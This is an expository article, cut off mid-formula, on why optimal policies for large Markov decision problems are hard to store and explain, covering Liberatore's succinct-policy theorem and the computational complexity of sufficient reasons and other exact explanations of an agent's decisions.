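# Why policies for very large decision problems are hard to explain, and what simplifying the explanation costs

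## Policies, state spaces and kinds of explanation

A policy is a rule that gives an agent an action for every situation it may meet. The agent may be a warehouse robot, a chess program or a firm that manages its stock, and the rule may be a table, a formula, a flow chart or a neural network. Economists, engineers and computer scientists have worked on policies since the 1950s, mostly on how to find good ones. Interest in explaining them is more recent. It grew with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards, because the learned policy is often a neural network, stored as a long list of numbers that a reader can't interpret. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the problem.

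Neural networks are only one reason policies are hard to explain. A policy has to cover every situation, and the number of situations grows so fast with the number of variables that even a policy with no hidden parts can be too long to write down, let alone read.

### A robot on a grid

The usual teaching example is a robot on a small board. *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1* (Gao, 2021) uses a board with three rows and four columns. The robot starts in the top left corner, and a wall fills the second cell of the middle row. A bad exit, worth −1, is at the right end of the middle row, and a good exit, worth +1, is directly below it. The robot can try to move up, down, left or right, and it moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8. We assume that the remaining 0.2 is split evenly between the two directions at right angles to the intended one, and that the robot stays put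 when it runs into the wall or the edge.

This is a complete Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a decision problem. The states are the eleven open cells, the actions are the four moves, the transition probabilities are the chances of ending up in each cell after each move, and the rewards are the numbers on the exits. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If history matters, the modeller can include the relevant part of it in the state, but this increases the number of states.

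A policy for this robot is a table of nine entries, one for each cell that is not an exit. Since each entry can be any of four moves, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 possible policies. What ranks them is value, the total reward that the robot can expect from a given state if it follows the policy from there on:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action that the policy gives in state s, R(s) is the reward there, and the sum weights the value of each possible next state s′ by its probability. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1 and no penalty for moving, the value of a cell is the chance of leaving by the good exit minus the chance of leaving by the bad one, provided the robot leaves at all.

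In the cell between the wall and the bad exit, the robot does better by pushing left into the wall than by following the natural plan of going down and then right. Pushing left usually leaves it where it is, but eventually it slips up or down, never into the bad exit, and can then reach the good exit with certainty, for a value of 1. Under the natural plan, the downward move slips into the bad exit one time in ten, and the value is about 0.75. If every step carries a penalty of 0.04, going down becomes the best move in that cell, because the penalties from waiting outweigh the risk of slipping into the bad exit.

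### How the numbers grow

A policy with nine entries hardly needs an explanation, and neither does one with a hundred, the number of cells in the larger grid of the textbook chapter *Decision Processes*. But position is rarely the only thing that varies. Adding ten doors to that grid, each open or shut, raises the number of states to 100 × 2¹⁰, or 102,400. In general, n yes-or-no variables give 2ⁿ states, so each further variable doubles the total.

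The office robot that Boutilier and colleagues use as their running example has ten states when the model tracks only its location and whether mail is waiting. Tracking whether the robot is carrying mail doubles this to twenty. Their full list of features (five locations, five degrees of tidiness in the laboratory, four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee) gives 400 states. A policy table needs a row for each of these, including any that the robot can never reach from where it starts. Such a table is impossible for chess or Go, which have 4.5 × 10⁴⁶ and 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions respectively, according to *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (Rust, 2018).

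The rules of chess fit on a few pages, even though the game has an enormous number of positions. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives a smaller example with ten coins and ten actions, where action i tosses coin i. That is nearly the whole description, and an eleventh coin barely lengthens it. But the problem has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a full transition table needs a probability for every action and every ordered pair of states, which is 10 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about 10.5 million numbers. Most of them are zero, since tossing one coin can lead to only two states. Without the zeros, the table still has 20,480 entries, and an eleventh coin more than doubles that number.

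Liberatore calls the short form a succinct representation, meaning a description that uses formulas, circuits or trees over the variables instead of a table with one row per state. Policies can also have succinct forms. "Always toss the first coin" takes five words, while the same policy written as a table takes 1,024 rows that all list the same action. Liberatore proved that some optimal policies almost certainly cannot be shortened like this.

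At the start of the field, the mathematician Richard Bellman complained in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) of the "price of excessive dimensionality" that came from optimising over whole sequences of decisions. Bellman proposed using a policy instead, arguing that nobody needs the full sequence in advance if a general prescription gives the right decision for whatever state the system is in now. But the prescription has to be stored. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, calculated that a table for three variables with 100 values each has a million entries, which was too many for the computers of the day. The exponential growth in computing power that larger decision problems demand is still called the curse of dimensionality, Bellman's name for it.

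### Many choices at once

Actions multiply in the same way as states. If the grid robot also had an arm with three settings and a lamp that switches on or off, each decision would be a choice among 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. With k independent on/off switches, there are 2ᵏ combinations. Rust therefore measures the size of a problem by its state variables and decision variables together.

Rust recounts that random sampling can break the curse of dimensionality for problems with continuous state variables and a finite list of choices, so the time needed for an approximate solution no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables. When the decisions also vary continuously, no algorithm avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

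In practice, people often split such problems into smaller ones. Rust describes a steel company whose inventory problem has about 18,000 dimensions, and approximates it with some 9,000 separate two-dimensional problems. If the firm decided only whether to reorder each of 9,000 items, it would have 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ joint actions to choose from, a number with more than 2,700 digits, but each separate problem would have only two actions. The explanations become shorter too, but they leave out anything that ties the items together, such as a shared budget or a full warehouse, unless the modeller adds it back.

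### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the robot pushed left in that cell, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. Saulières adds a level in between for explanations of a particular sequence of actions, and notes that researchers have not agreed on one way to classify the methods.

People who investigate an accident usually want a local explanation. *STACHE* (2025) gives the example of a taxi agent that generally drives well but then steers into a wall. Its method looks for neighbouring states in which the agent would have acted the same way, and for small changes to the state that would have altered the action. On the grid, the robot beside the bad exit would still go left if it stood one cell higher, but would go right if it stood one cell lower. Such an explanation can be exact without showing how the robot would act elsewhere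 on the grid.

Someone who has to approve a system before its release needs a global explanation, which *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) calls the less mature area. One of its criticisms is that summaries of a policy often rest on a limited set of recorded runs, with no formal check on how closely the summaries match the policy's actual decision-making or how well they carry over to new situations.

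### Decision trees and surrogates

The most common simple form for a whole policy is a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the state. The reader starts at the top question, called the root, and follows the branches that fit the state to a leaf, which gives the action. Here is a tree for the grid. Is the robot in the bottom row? If so, go right. If not, is it in the first column? If so, go down. If not, is it in the last column? If so, go up. Otherwise, go left. If steps carry no penalty, this tree gives an optimal move in all nine cells.

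A decision tree can itself be the policy that controls the agent. *TREX* (2026) describes such agents as intrinsically explainable, in contrast to post-hoc methods, which interpret an agent after it has been trained. One post-hoc method is to build a surrogate, a simpler policy that imitates the original and serves as an explanation of it. Of the works Saulières classifies, 34 build surrogates of policies, and half of those surrogates are decision trees.

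The difference is easy to overlook because the two trees may look identical. A reader who correctly follows a tree that is the policy will always know what the agent will do, whereas a reader who correctly follows a surrogate can be wrong. Suppose someone shortens the grid tree by dropping the question about the last column. The shortened tree differs from the original only in the top right corner, where it sends the robot left and risks a slip down into the bad exit. A robot that starts in the top left corner never enters that cell under either tree, so the two perform identically from there, but a robot that starts in the top right corner loses about 0.22 in value. The surrogate's accuracy therefore depends on which states one counts and whether one compares actions or rewards.

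Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, say that the more understandable a model is, the lower its accuracy. The three-question tree shows that this is only a tendency, since it is both short and optimal. Krajna and colleagues also observe that imitating a trained policy preserves the agent's own performance, but that the imitation becomes less useful as an explanation as it grows more complex.

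### What the policy does and why

Even the full grid tree, which gives the right action in every cell, does not show why the robot takes that action. Its last leaf assigns the same action to three cells. In the two in the top row, the robot is starting the long route around the left side of the board. In the third, it is pushing against a wall until it slips. Checking the tree against the robot's behaviour would not reveal this difference in reasons.

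Krajna and colleagues make a related distinction between what happened and why, using the example of a car that stops in the road. "A pedestrian appeared in front of it" reports what happened. On their account, explaining why means looking ahead and saying that the car would have hit the pedestrian if it had not stopped. For a policy that maximises value, this kind of why-explanation compares the expected consequences of the available actions.

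Boutilier and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which an office robot has both mail and coffee to deliver. Mail delivery always succeeds, while coffee delivery succeeds with probability 0.3 on each attempt but earns three times as much. With two steps left, the robot fetches the mail. With three steps left in the same situation, it fetches the coffee, because it has time for two attempts and the expected reward is 2.43, against 2.0 for the mail. A table of actions would record the switch, but explaining it requires the two expected rewards and the probabilities behind them.

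We can give that kind of reason because the robot's policy came from an explicit calculation of value. A trained network may produce the same actions in a different way, and comparing consequences would then justify an action without describing how the network produced it.

### Three limits

Memory, computation and human understanding all limit how a large policy can be explained. The policy or the explanation has to fit in the available memory, and deriving an exact explanation may take too long to be practical. A person also has to be able to follow the result.

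Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the others. A short answer can be impossible to compute. Liberatore's example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. The answer is a single bit, but no algorithm can find it in every case. A compact description can also be unreadable. To save memory, Bellman and Dreyfus replaced the table of values with the coefficients of a polynomial approximation, so that a problem with five variables needed 252 numbers instead of ten billion. These fit easily into a computer, but a reader would learn very little from them about what to do in any given state.

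An explanation can also be readable and true without helping the reader predict what the agent will do. "In every state, take the action with the highest expected value" is easy to follow and true of every optimal policy. But to predict the agent's next action from it, the reader has to work out the values, which is the calculation the explanation was meant to make unnecessary.

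## How much memory an optimal policy can need

With n yes-or-no variables, an optimal policy always fits in a table of 2ⁿ rows, and some optimal policies fit in a sentence. But some problems with short descriptions almost certainly have no short optimal policy in any notation. For those problems, a complete and exact account of what an agent following an optimal policy does in every state can't be short either, because it is itself a way of writing down the policy.

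### Tables and short descriptions

When a decision problem is given as a table, finding an optimal policy is easy in the theoretical sense. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) explains how to turn the table into a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

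A succinct representation of the same problem is a much smaller input than a table. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states, so a method whose running time is the cube of the number of states would need about 10²⁷ steps. This running time is polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the number of variables, because each added variable multiplies it by eight. Liberatore points out that the problem looks easier in table form only because the table makes the input larger.

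The problem is very hard relative to its short description. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that deciding whether any plan reaches a goal with at least a given probability is PSPACE-complete if the plan must end after a polynomial number of actions, and EXP-complete without that limit. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as difficult as everything in it. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

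### Hard to find does not mean long

The difficulty of finding an optimal policy does not imply that the policy must be long. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) compares the problem to colouring a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A valid colouring of 1,000 points with three colours is just a list of 1,000 colours, yet nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

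An optimal policy can be short and still be hard to find. If every planning problem had a short optimal policy, an engineer could find it once, store it and use it from then on. Showing that some problems have no short optimal policy therefore requires an argument that holds even if the engineer has unlimited time to search.

### Liberatore's theorem

Liberatore proved that some succinct MDPs have no optimal policy that can be written as a circuit of polynomial size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that here takes the state as input and gives the action as output. Its size is measured relative to the description of the MDP plus the horizon, the number of steps the agent will take. Any policy that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has a circuit of polynomial size, so the result also covers decision trees, programs and neural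 networks.

The proof divides choosing an action into two stages. In the first, which complexity theorists call preprocessing or compilation, an engineer sees the MDP and can compute for as long as necessary, but can keep only notes of polynomial size. In the second, the engineer sees the current state and has to name the best action in polynomial time. A small policy circuit would be enough for this, so Liberatore looked for an MDP for which no notes of that size are enough.

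The MDP is built around satisfiability. Given a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The agent plays a game with n variables:

1. It repeats an action that adds a random variable, or the negation of one, to a sequence. After enough repetitions, the sequence spells out a list of three-part clauses.
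2. It declares the list satisfiable or unsatisfiable.
3. It sets each variable to true or false at random.

Declaring "unsatisfiable" always gives a reward of 2. Declaring "satisfiable" gives a reward of 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the random assignment makes every clause true, and 1 otherwise. With three variables, the larger reward is 16. If no assignment works, declaring "satisfiable" gives 1, which is worse than 2. If exactly one of the eight assignments works, it gives 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 16 = 2.875 on average, which is better than 2. The optimal policy therefore gives the correct answer for every list.

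The clauses are part of the state, not the description of the MDP. A single MDP with a description of polynomial size has states for every possible list of clauses over n variables, and its optimal policy encodes the answer for each one. Ten variables allow 960 clauses with three different variables each, which gives about 10²⁸⁹ different sets of clauses. The engineer cannot learn which set will come up by studying the MDP in advance. If the optimal policy had a small circuit for every n, the same circuits would solve satisfiability, and every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, would have small circuits.

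Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that if NP had small circuits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, meaning that two levels would be enough to express every question in it. The hierarchy sorts problems by the form of the question. The first level includes questions such as "is there an x that works?" The second includes questions such as "is there an x that works for every y?", and each higher level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Most complexity theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely.

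Liberatore describes the memory needed as exponential in the introduction, but proves only that it is more than polynomial. In this game, it is less than exponential in the size of the MDP, because storing the clauses takes more than 24n³ state variables and a circuit that tries all 2ⁿ assignments plays optimally.

The theorem also applies only to policies whose actions are quick to work out. Without this requirement, the description of the MDP, with an instruction to solve it and take the best action, would always be a short optimal policy. So some problems have no optimal policy that is both short and quick to use.

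### The assumption is still open

As of December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted Liberatore's assumption that NP lacks small circuits. A proof would also show that NP differs from P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect to live to see a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that P and NP differ. Liberatore's assumption is a stronger claim, so it deserves no more confidence than that and perhaps a little less.

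Two recent proofs came close to the question but did not answer it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Fortnow explains that the result does not carry over to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and that even the matching statement for those circuits would be weaker than the claim that some NP problems have no small circuits.

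A month earlier, Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability with three-part clauses takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. The new algorithm takes time 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. This does not make satisfiability polynomial, so Liberatore's theorem stands, but for very large n the optimal policy in the game has a much smaller circuit than exhaustive search would give. The new algorithm may make no difference in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that a similar algorithm from OpenAI is still an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

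Liberatore showed that if P equals PSPACE, every succinct MDP with a polynomial horizon has a small optimal policy, provided that the policy can take past states into account. Proving the theorem for such policies without any assumption would therefore show that P and PSPACE differ, which is also a major open problem.

### Policies that are only roughly optimal

Liberatore's theorem is about policies that are exactly optimal, but the satisfiability game has a short policy that is nearly optimal, which is to always declare "unsatisfiable". With three variables, the game draws 216 random clauses, and the chance that any assignment satisfies them all is tiny. From the start of the game, the short policy's value is less than 10⁻¹¹ below the optimum, even though the policy gives the wrong answer in every state where the clauses are satisfiable.

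Allender and colleagues proved that other problems have no such escape. They used a game between Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, and Arthur, who can flip coins but has only polynomial time. Merlin tries to convince Arthur that a statement is true, and Arthur tests him with random questions. Merlin can always succeed if the statement is true, but if it is false, Arthur will almost certainly catch him, whatever he replies. Earlier work had shown that every problem in PSPACE has a game of this kind.

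In their MDP, the state is everything in Arthur's memory, the agent's actions are Merlin's replies, and the agent earns a reward if Arthur accepts. If a small circuit could earn even a modest share of the best possible reward, someone could connect it to Arthur and play the game many times. Arthur would eventually accept if the statement were true and almost never if it were false, so the combined circuit would decide whether the statement was true.

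If some problem in PSPACE has no small circuits, then some MDPs have no small policy that earns even 1% of the optimum. This assumption is safer than Liberatore's, because PSPACE contains all of NP. Accepting a large loss of value therefore does not guarantee a small policy.

### The best policy that fits in memory

If the optimal policy is too long to store, the practical task is to find the best policy that fits in memory. Liberatore worked out how hard this is for a polynomial horizon, and did the same for value functions, which give the expected reward from each state.

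| Question about a succinct MDP | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does this policy earn more than k? | PP-complete |
| Does any policy of size at most z earn at least k? | NPᴾᴾ-complete |
| Does any policy, of whatever size, earn at least k? | PSPACE-hard |
| Is there a correct value function of size at most z with a starting value of at least k? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, if each action has a short list of possible outcomes |

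PP contains problems that amount to asking whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. NPᴾᴾ contains problems that can be solved by guessing an answer and checking it by solving a PP problem. NPᴾᴾ includes the whole polynomial hierarchy, so the memory limit makes the search only slightly easier. Looking for a small value function is easier still, because its class, Σ₂ᵖ, is only the second level of that hierarchy.

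Evaluating a policy requires adding up the rewards over an exponential number of possible histories, but a value function can be checked one state at a time, because the value of each state must equal its own reward plus the average value of the states that follow. A single state that breaks this rule shows that the function is wrong.

But the easier search can miss good policies. Liberatore's results imply that some short policies have no short value function, provided that Σ₂ᵖ and NPᴾᴾ differ. A variant of the satisfiability game illustrates the problem. The agent draws random clauses, sets the variables at random, and earns 1 if every clause is true. It has no decisions to make, so its policy takes one line. Its value after the draw is the share of assignments that satisfy the clauses, and an exact value function must give that share for every possible list of clauses.

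Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, found the same gap in problems where the agent does have choices. They constructed MDPs in which very simple circuits, with a fixed number of layers, can represent the model and the optimal policy, but computing the optimal values is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some simple MDPs have optimal action values that need exponentially large circuits if the number of layers is fixed. This is weaker evidence, because circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot efficiently compute even whether an odd number of switches is on.

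The gap means that a policy can be short even when the expected rewards that justify it take a lot of space to write out. A reader might learn exactly what the agent does from a page of rules but still need an enormous calculation to see why those actions are best.

### Worst cases and structured problems

All these theorems concern worst cases and use MDPs designed to be difficult. Boutilier and colleagues argue that many real planning problems have structure that algorithms can exploit. When their office robot picks up the mail, for example, only the two facts about mail change. If nobody rewards the robot for a tidy laboratory, and tidiness affects nothing else, the planner can drop that feature and reduce the 400 states to 80 without losing any value.

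Sometimes the optimal policy is shorter than the problem. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk describe building a sand castle, where an attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. Digging produces a moat half the time, and a failed attempt to build destroys an existing moat half the time. With two actions left and no moat, digging first gives a 0.375 chance of a castle, while trying to build twice gives 0.4375. Building remains the better choice however many actions are left, although the margin shrinks, so the optimal policy is "always build".

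A well-structured description does not guarantee a short policy. In the MDPs of Allender and colleagues, each variable depends on only a few others at the previous step, and the reward depends on a single variable. Planning researchers hope to exploit this kind of structure. But local effects spread over many steps, just as a computer can carry out any calculation through a long series of simple operations. Feng and Zhong likewise constructed MDPs whose models are very simple but in which finding the optimal action is NP-complete.

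Allender and colleagues also note that, for some choices of the underlying problem, every small policy performs very badly on very many inputs, not just in a few odd states. These results don't show that a particular warehouse or office needs a long policy, but they do mean that an engineer who expects a short one has to find evidence for it in that specific problem.

### Short but unreadable

Go seems to be a counterexample. It has too many positions to list in a table, yet neural networks that play it very well fit on an ordinary computer. A network with 50 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes.

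This does not contradict the theorems, which describe how memory grows across a family of ever larger problems and so set no minimum for one game on a board of fixed size. The networks play strongly, but nobody knows how close they come to optimal play on the full board. Many Go programs also search ahead before each move, so the stored network is only part of the policy. Liberatore describes the general alternative of working out only the next action instead of storing a complete policy. This saves memory, but the agent has to solve a hard problem at every step.

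Go shows that a policy can be short but unreadable. A reader can't learn where to play from any single parameter, and predicting a move by hand would take millions of multiplications. A full table would be easy to read one row at a time, but too large to store.

A policy's length also depends on the notation. The rule "go left if an odd number of the 30 switches are on, and otherwise go right" takes one sentence in English and needs only a small circuit. But a decision tree that tests one switch at a time needs 2³⁰ leaves, more than a billion, because changing any switch changes the answer. A small tree can always be converted into a small circuit, so a policy with no small circuit has no small tree either. As the switch rule shows, the converse is false, so a policy with a compact neural network may have no exact decision tree of readable size.

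## How much computation an exact explanation of a decision takes

When a policy is too long to read, people can still ask about one decision at a time. The exact answer may be only a few words long, but finding it can take far more computation than choosing the action did. This is true of two common kinds of explanation, sufficient reasons and Shapley values. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the action, whatever values the other features take. Shapley values divide the credit for the action, or for the agent's expected reward, among the features.

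### Sufficient reasons

Suppose a warehouse robot tracks four yes-or-no features: whether a person is near, whether the aisle is blocked, whether the robot is carrying a parcel and whether its battery is low. It stops if a person is near, or if it is carrying a parcel and the aisle is blocked. Otherwise it drives on. All four features are now true, so it stops.

"A person is near" is a sufficient reason for stopping, because the robot stops in all eight states with a person nearby. "The aisle is blocked and the robot is carrying a parcel" is another, because the robot stops in all four states that fit it. Neither reason still guarantees stopping if a feature is removed, so both are minimal. Only the first is a minimum sufficient reason, meaning that no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational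 Complexity*, consider the smallest reasons the most interesting, because a reason with fewer features gives more information about the decision.

A simple procedure finds a minimal reason. It starts with all the features, which together always guarantee the action, then checks them one at a time and drops each one if the rest still guarantee the action. The result depends on the order, so the procedure ends with the blocked aisle and the parcel if it checks the person first, but with only the person if it checks that feature last.

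Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. Under the odd-or-even rule for 30 switches, changing any one switch changes the action, so the only sufficient reason lists all 30.

A sufficient reason, like the decision tree for the grid robot, is exact about the action but does not show why the agent takes it.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer four questions about a single decision. Their models have two possible outputs, like the robot's "stop" and "drive on". Explaining policies with more actions is at least as hard, because two-action policies are a special case.

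| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the action? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the action? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many of the matching states lead to a given action? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

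The class coNP contains problems where a counterexample is easy to check, and #P contains problems of counting solutions.

In a decision tree, checking a proposed reason is easy. The checker starts at the root, follows the matching branch when a question is about a feature in the reason, and follows both branches otherwise. The reason is sufficient if every leaf the checker reaches gives the same action. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because any subset of the features is a candidate, and forty features have about a trillion subsets. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method always finds the smallest one.

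A linear model adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. The robot's policy gives four points for a person, two for a blocked aisle, two for a parcel and none for a low battery, and the robot stops if the total is four or more. To find the smallest reason for an action, we rank the features by how strongly they favour it and take them in that order until the action is certain. Here the person is enough, because that feature alone scores four points.

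Neural networks are the hardest to explain exactly because they can simulate any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Checking that a set of features is enough to fix the decision is therefore at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. Finding the smallest such set means asking whether some set of a given size fixes the decision for all values of the other features, and questions of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

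The last row of the table reverses the order of trees and linear models, so neither is easier to explain in general. Barceló and colleagues note that their results concern worst cases. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the model, so a polynomial-time computation can still take very long on the enormous tree for the 30 switches.

Most methods for neural networks therefore look for a minimal reason instead of a minimum one, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). They use the dropping procedure, which needs only one check per feature, and run each check with a verifier, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that none exists. To make the checks easier, they can let the other features vary only within a chosen distance of their current values, which gives a weaker guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the checks by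 merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so a reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

Restricting the network's structure also reduces the computation. A neural additive model processes each feature in a separate small network and adds up the results, so no feature changes the effect of another, as in a linear model. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* reports that the number of checks needed to find a minimum reason in such a model grows only linearly with the number of features.

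### Reasons that nearly always work

A user might accept a reason with exceptions, such as "the aisle is blocked" when the robot stops in six of the eight states with a blocked aisle, or 75%. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of features δ-relevant if fixing them preserves the action with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. The blocked aisle alone is a δ-relevant set when δ is 0.75.

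Allowing exceptions makes the problem harder in the worst case, because a single counterexample refutes a strict guarantee, while refuting "at least 75%" requires counting the exceptions. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NPᴾᴾ-complete for any δ that is at least 1/2 and less than 1. Finding the best policy that fits in a given memory is in the same class.

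In practice, the counting is easier than the search for a small set. Trying random values for the other features estimates the probability well enough, unless it is very close to δ. The search remains hard even without such close cases. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that, for a decision with d features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d¹⁻ᵅ of the smallest, for any α above zero, unless P equals NP. Listing every feature gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest, so a fast algorithm can't guarantee much better than that.

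The search is again easier for decision trees, because counting is easy in a tree. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves that the search is in NP for trees, the same class as the search for a strict reason.

The probability also depends on how often each state occurs. Wäldchen and colleagues treat all combinations of features as equally likely, in which case a blocked aisle makes the robot stop with probability 0.75. If the robot is carrying a parcel 90% of the time and, independently, a person is nearby half the time, the probability is 0.95.

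### Several decisions in a row

An agent's decisions are connected, so explaining several together can be shorter than explaining each one separately. Suppose the warehouse robot stops at two consecutive steps because a person is near, and anyone near the robot always stays near for at least one more step. Separate explanations would state "a person is near" twice. But a person who is near at the first step must also be near at the second, so one fact explains both stops.

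*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extends sufficient reasons to sequences like this. An explanation is a choice of features at each step that forces the whole sequence of actions, given the rules for which states can follow each state. An engineer has to supply these rules, and the guarantee fails if they are wrong.

The most direct method copies the network once for each step, joins the copies into one large network and explains its output as a single decision. Since checking even one copy is hard, the time can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Bassan and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives, including one that explains each step separately and ignores the connections between steps, and another that works forward through the sequence so that each check needs only one copy of the network.

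The last alternative starts from sets of features whose change could alter an action. For the robot's single stop, the smallest such sets are {person, aisle} and {person, parcel}. A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from each set, because otherwise the whole set could change and the robot might drive on. The person is in both sets, so the person alone is a minimum reason. This method works well in practice because small changes often alter a neural network's output, which makes small sets easy to find.

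Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on agents in a grid world with eight features per state and four actions. They explained 931 sequences of up to 14 steps, with a time limit of three hours per step.

| Method | Type of reason sought | Average time | Average number of features | Sequences solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per step | Minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Each step separately | Minimal for each step | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
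| Forward | Minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| One copy per step | Minimum | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
| Each step separately | Minimum for each step | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
| Forward | Minimum | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Backward | Minimum | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The averages exclude sequences that timed out, so they overstate the performance of the two methods that solved fewer than a third of the sequences. The backward method clearly did best among those that guarantee a minimum explanation. In one eight-step sequence, it found that five of the 64 feature values were enough to force every move: some of the location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

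These are small problems. The second test, a robot navigation task, had nine features and three actions. The backward method can still take exponential time in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues also tried popular methods that don't use a verifier. These worked on larger problems but often returned features that did not guarantee the actions.

### Why one action is worth more than another

Another kind of exact explanation shows that an action is best by adding up rewards. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, start from the fact that a policy's value is the sum, over all states, of the reward in each state multiplied by the expected (and, if necessary, discounted) number of visits to it.

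This sum has one term for each state, but rewards usually depend on only a few facts. Khan and colleagues therefore group all states that give the same value of a reward variable. Their course-advising problem has 117.4 million states, but its rewards depend on two degree requirements, each met or not, so the sum has only four terms.

A minimal explanation consists of the fewest terms in an action's value that prove the action is best, even if every omitted term brought the lowest possible reward. Suppose an action is worth 10, made up of terms of 6, 3 and 1, and no reward is below zero. The first term is enough if the next-best action is worth 5, but the first two are needed if it is worth 8.

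In experiments on 182 states of the course-advising problem, one term was enough to explain the decision in 134 states, and the other 48 needed two. On average, the second-best action was worth 46% as much as the best in the one-term cases and 81% as much in the two-term cases. In a problem about prompting people with dementia as they wash their hands, explanations in 382 states needed two to six of the 19 terms.

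On a laptop of the time, an explanation took about one second for course advising and four for handwashing. These times exclude computing the optimal policy and the second-best action, which Khan and colleagues had already done. Calculating the expected visits can take time proportional to the cube of the number of states. They avoided this with decision diagrams, which merge states that have equal values, so the speed depends on the problem having such states.

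The finished explanation is a filled-in template. One example recommends two computer science courses because they lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", as often as any other choice. The proof also depends on the value of the alternatives, which the student does not see. In a study with 37 students, respondents said they could understand 59% of the explanations without further information. Many of those who wanted more asked for the same figures for other courses or asked how the system had calculated its probabilities. Students initially disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine cases. The explanation proves only that an action is best according to the model, and in most of the other 17 cases students cared about something the model left out, such as their interests.

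### Shapley values

Sufficient reasons either include a feature or leave it out. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its members, give each feature a number instead. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C) ]

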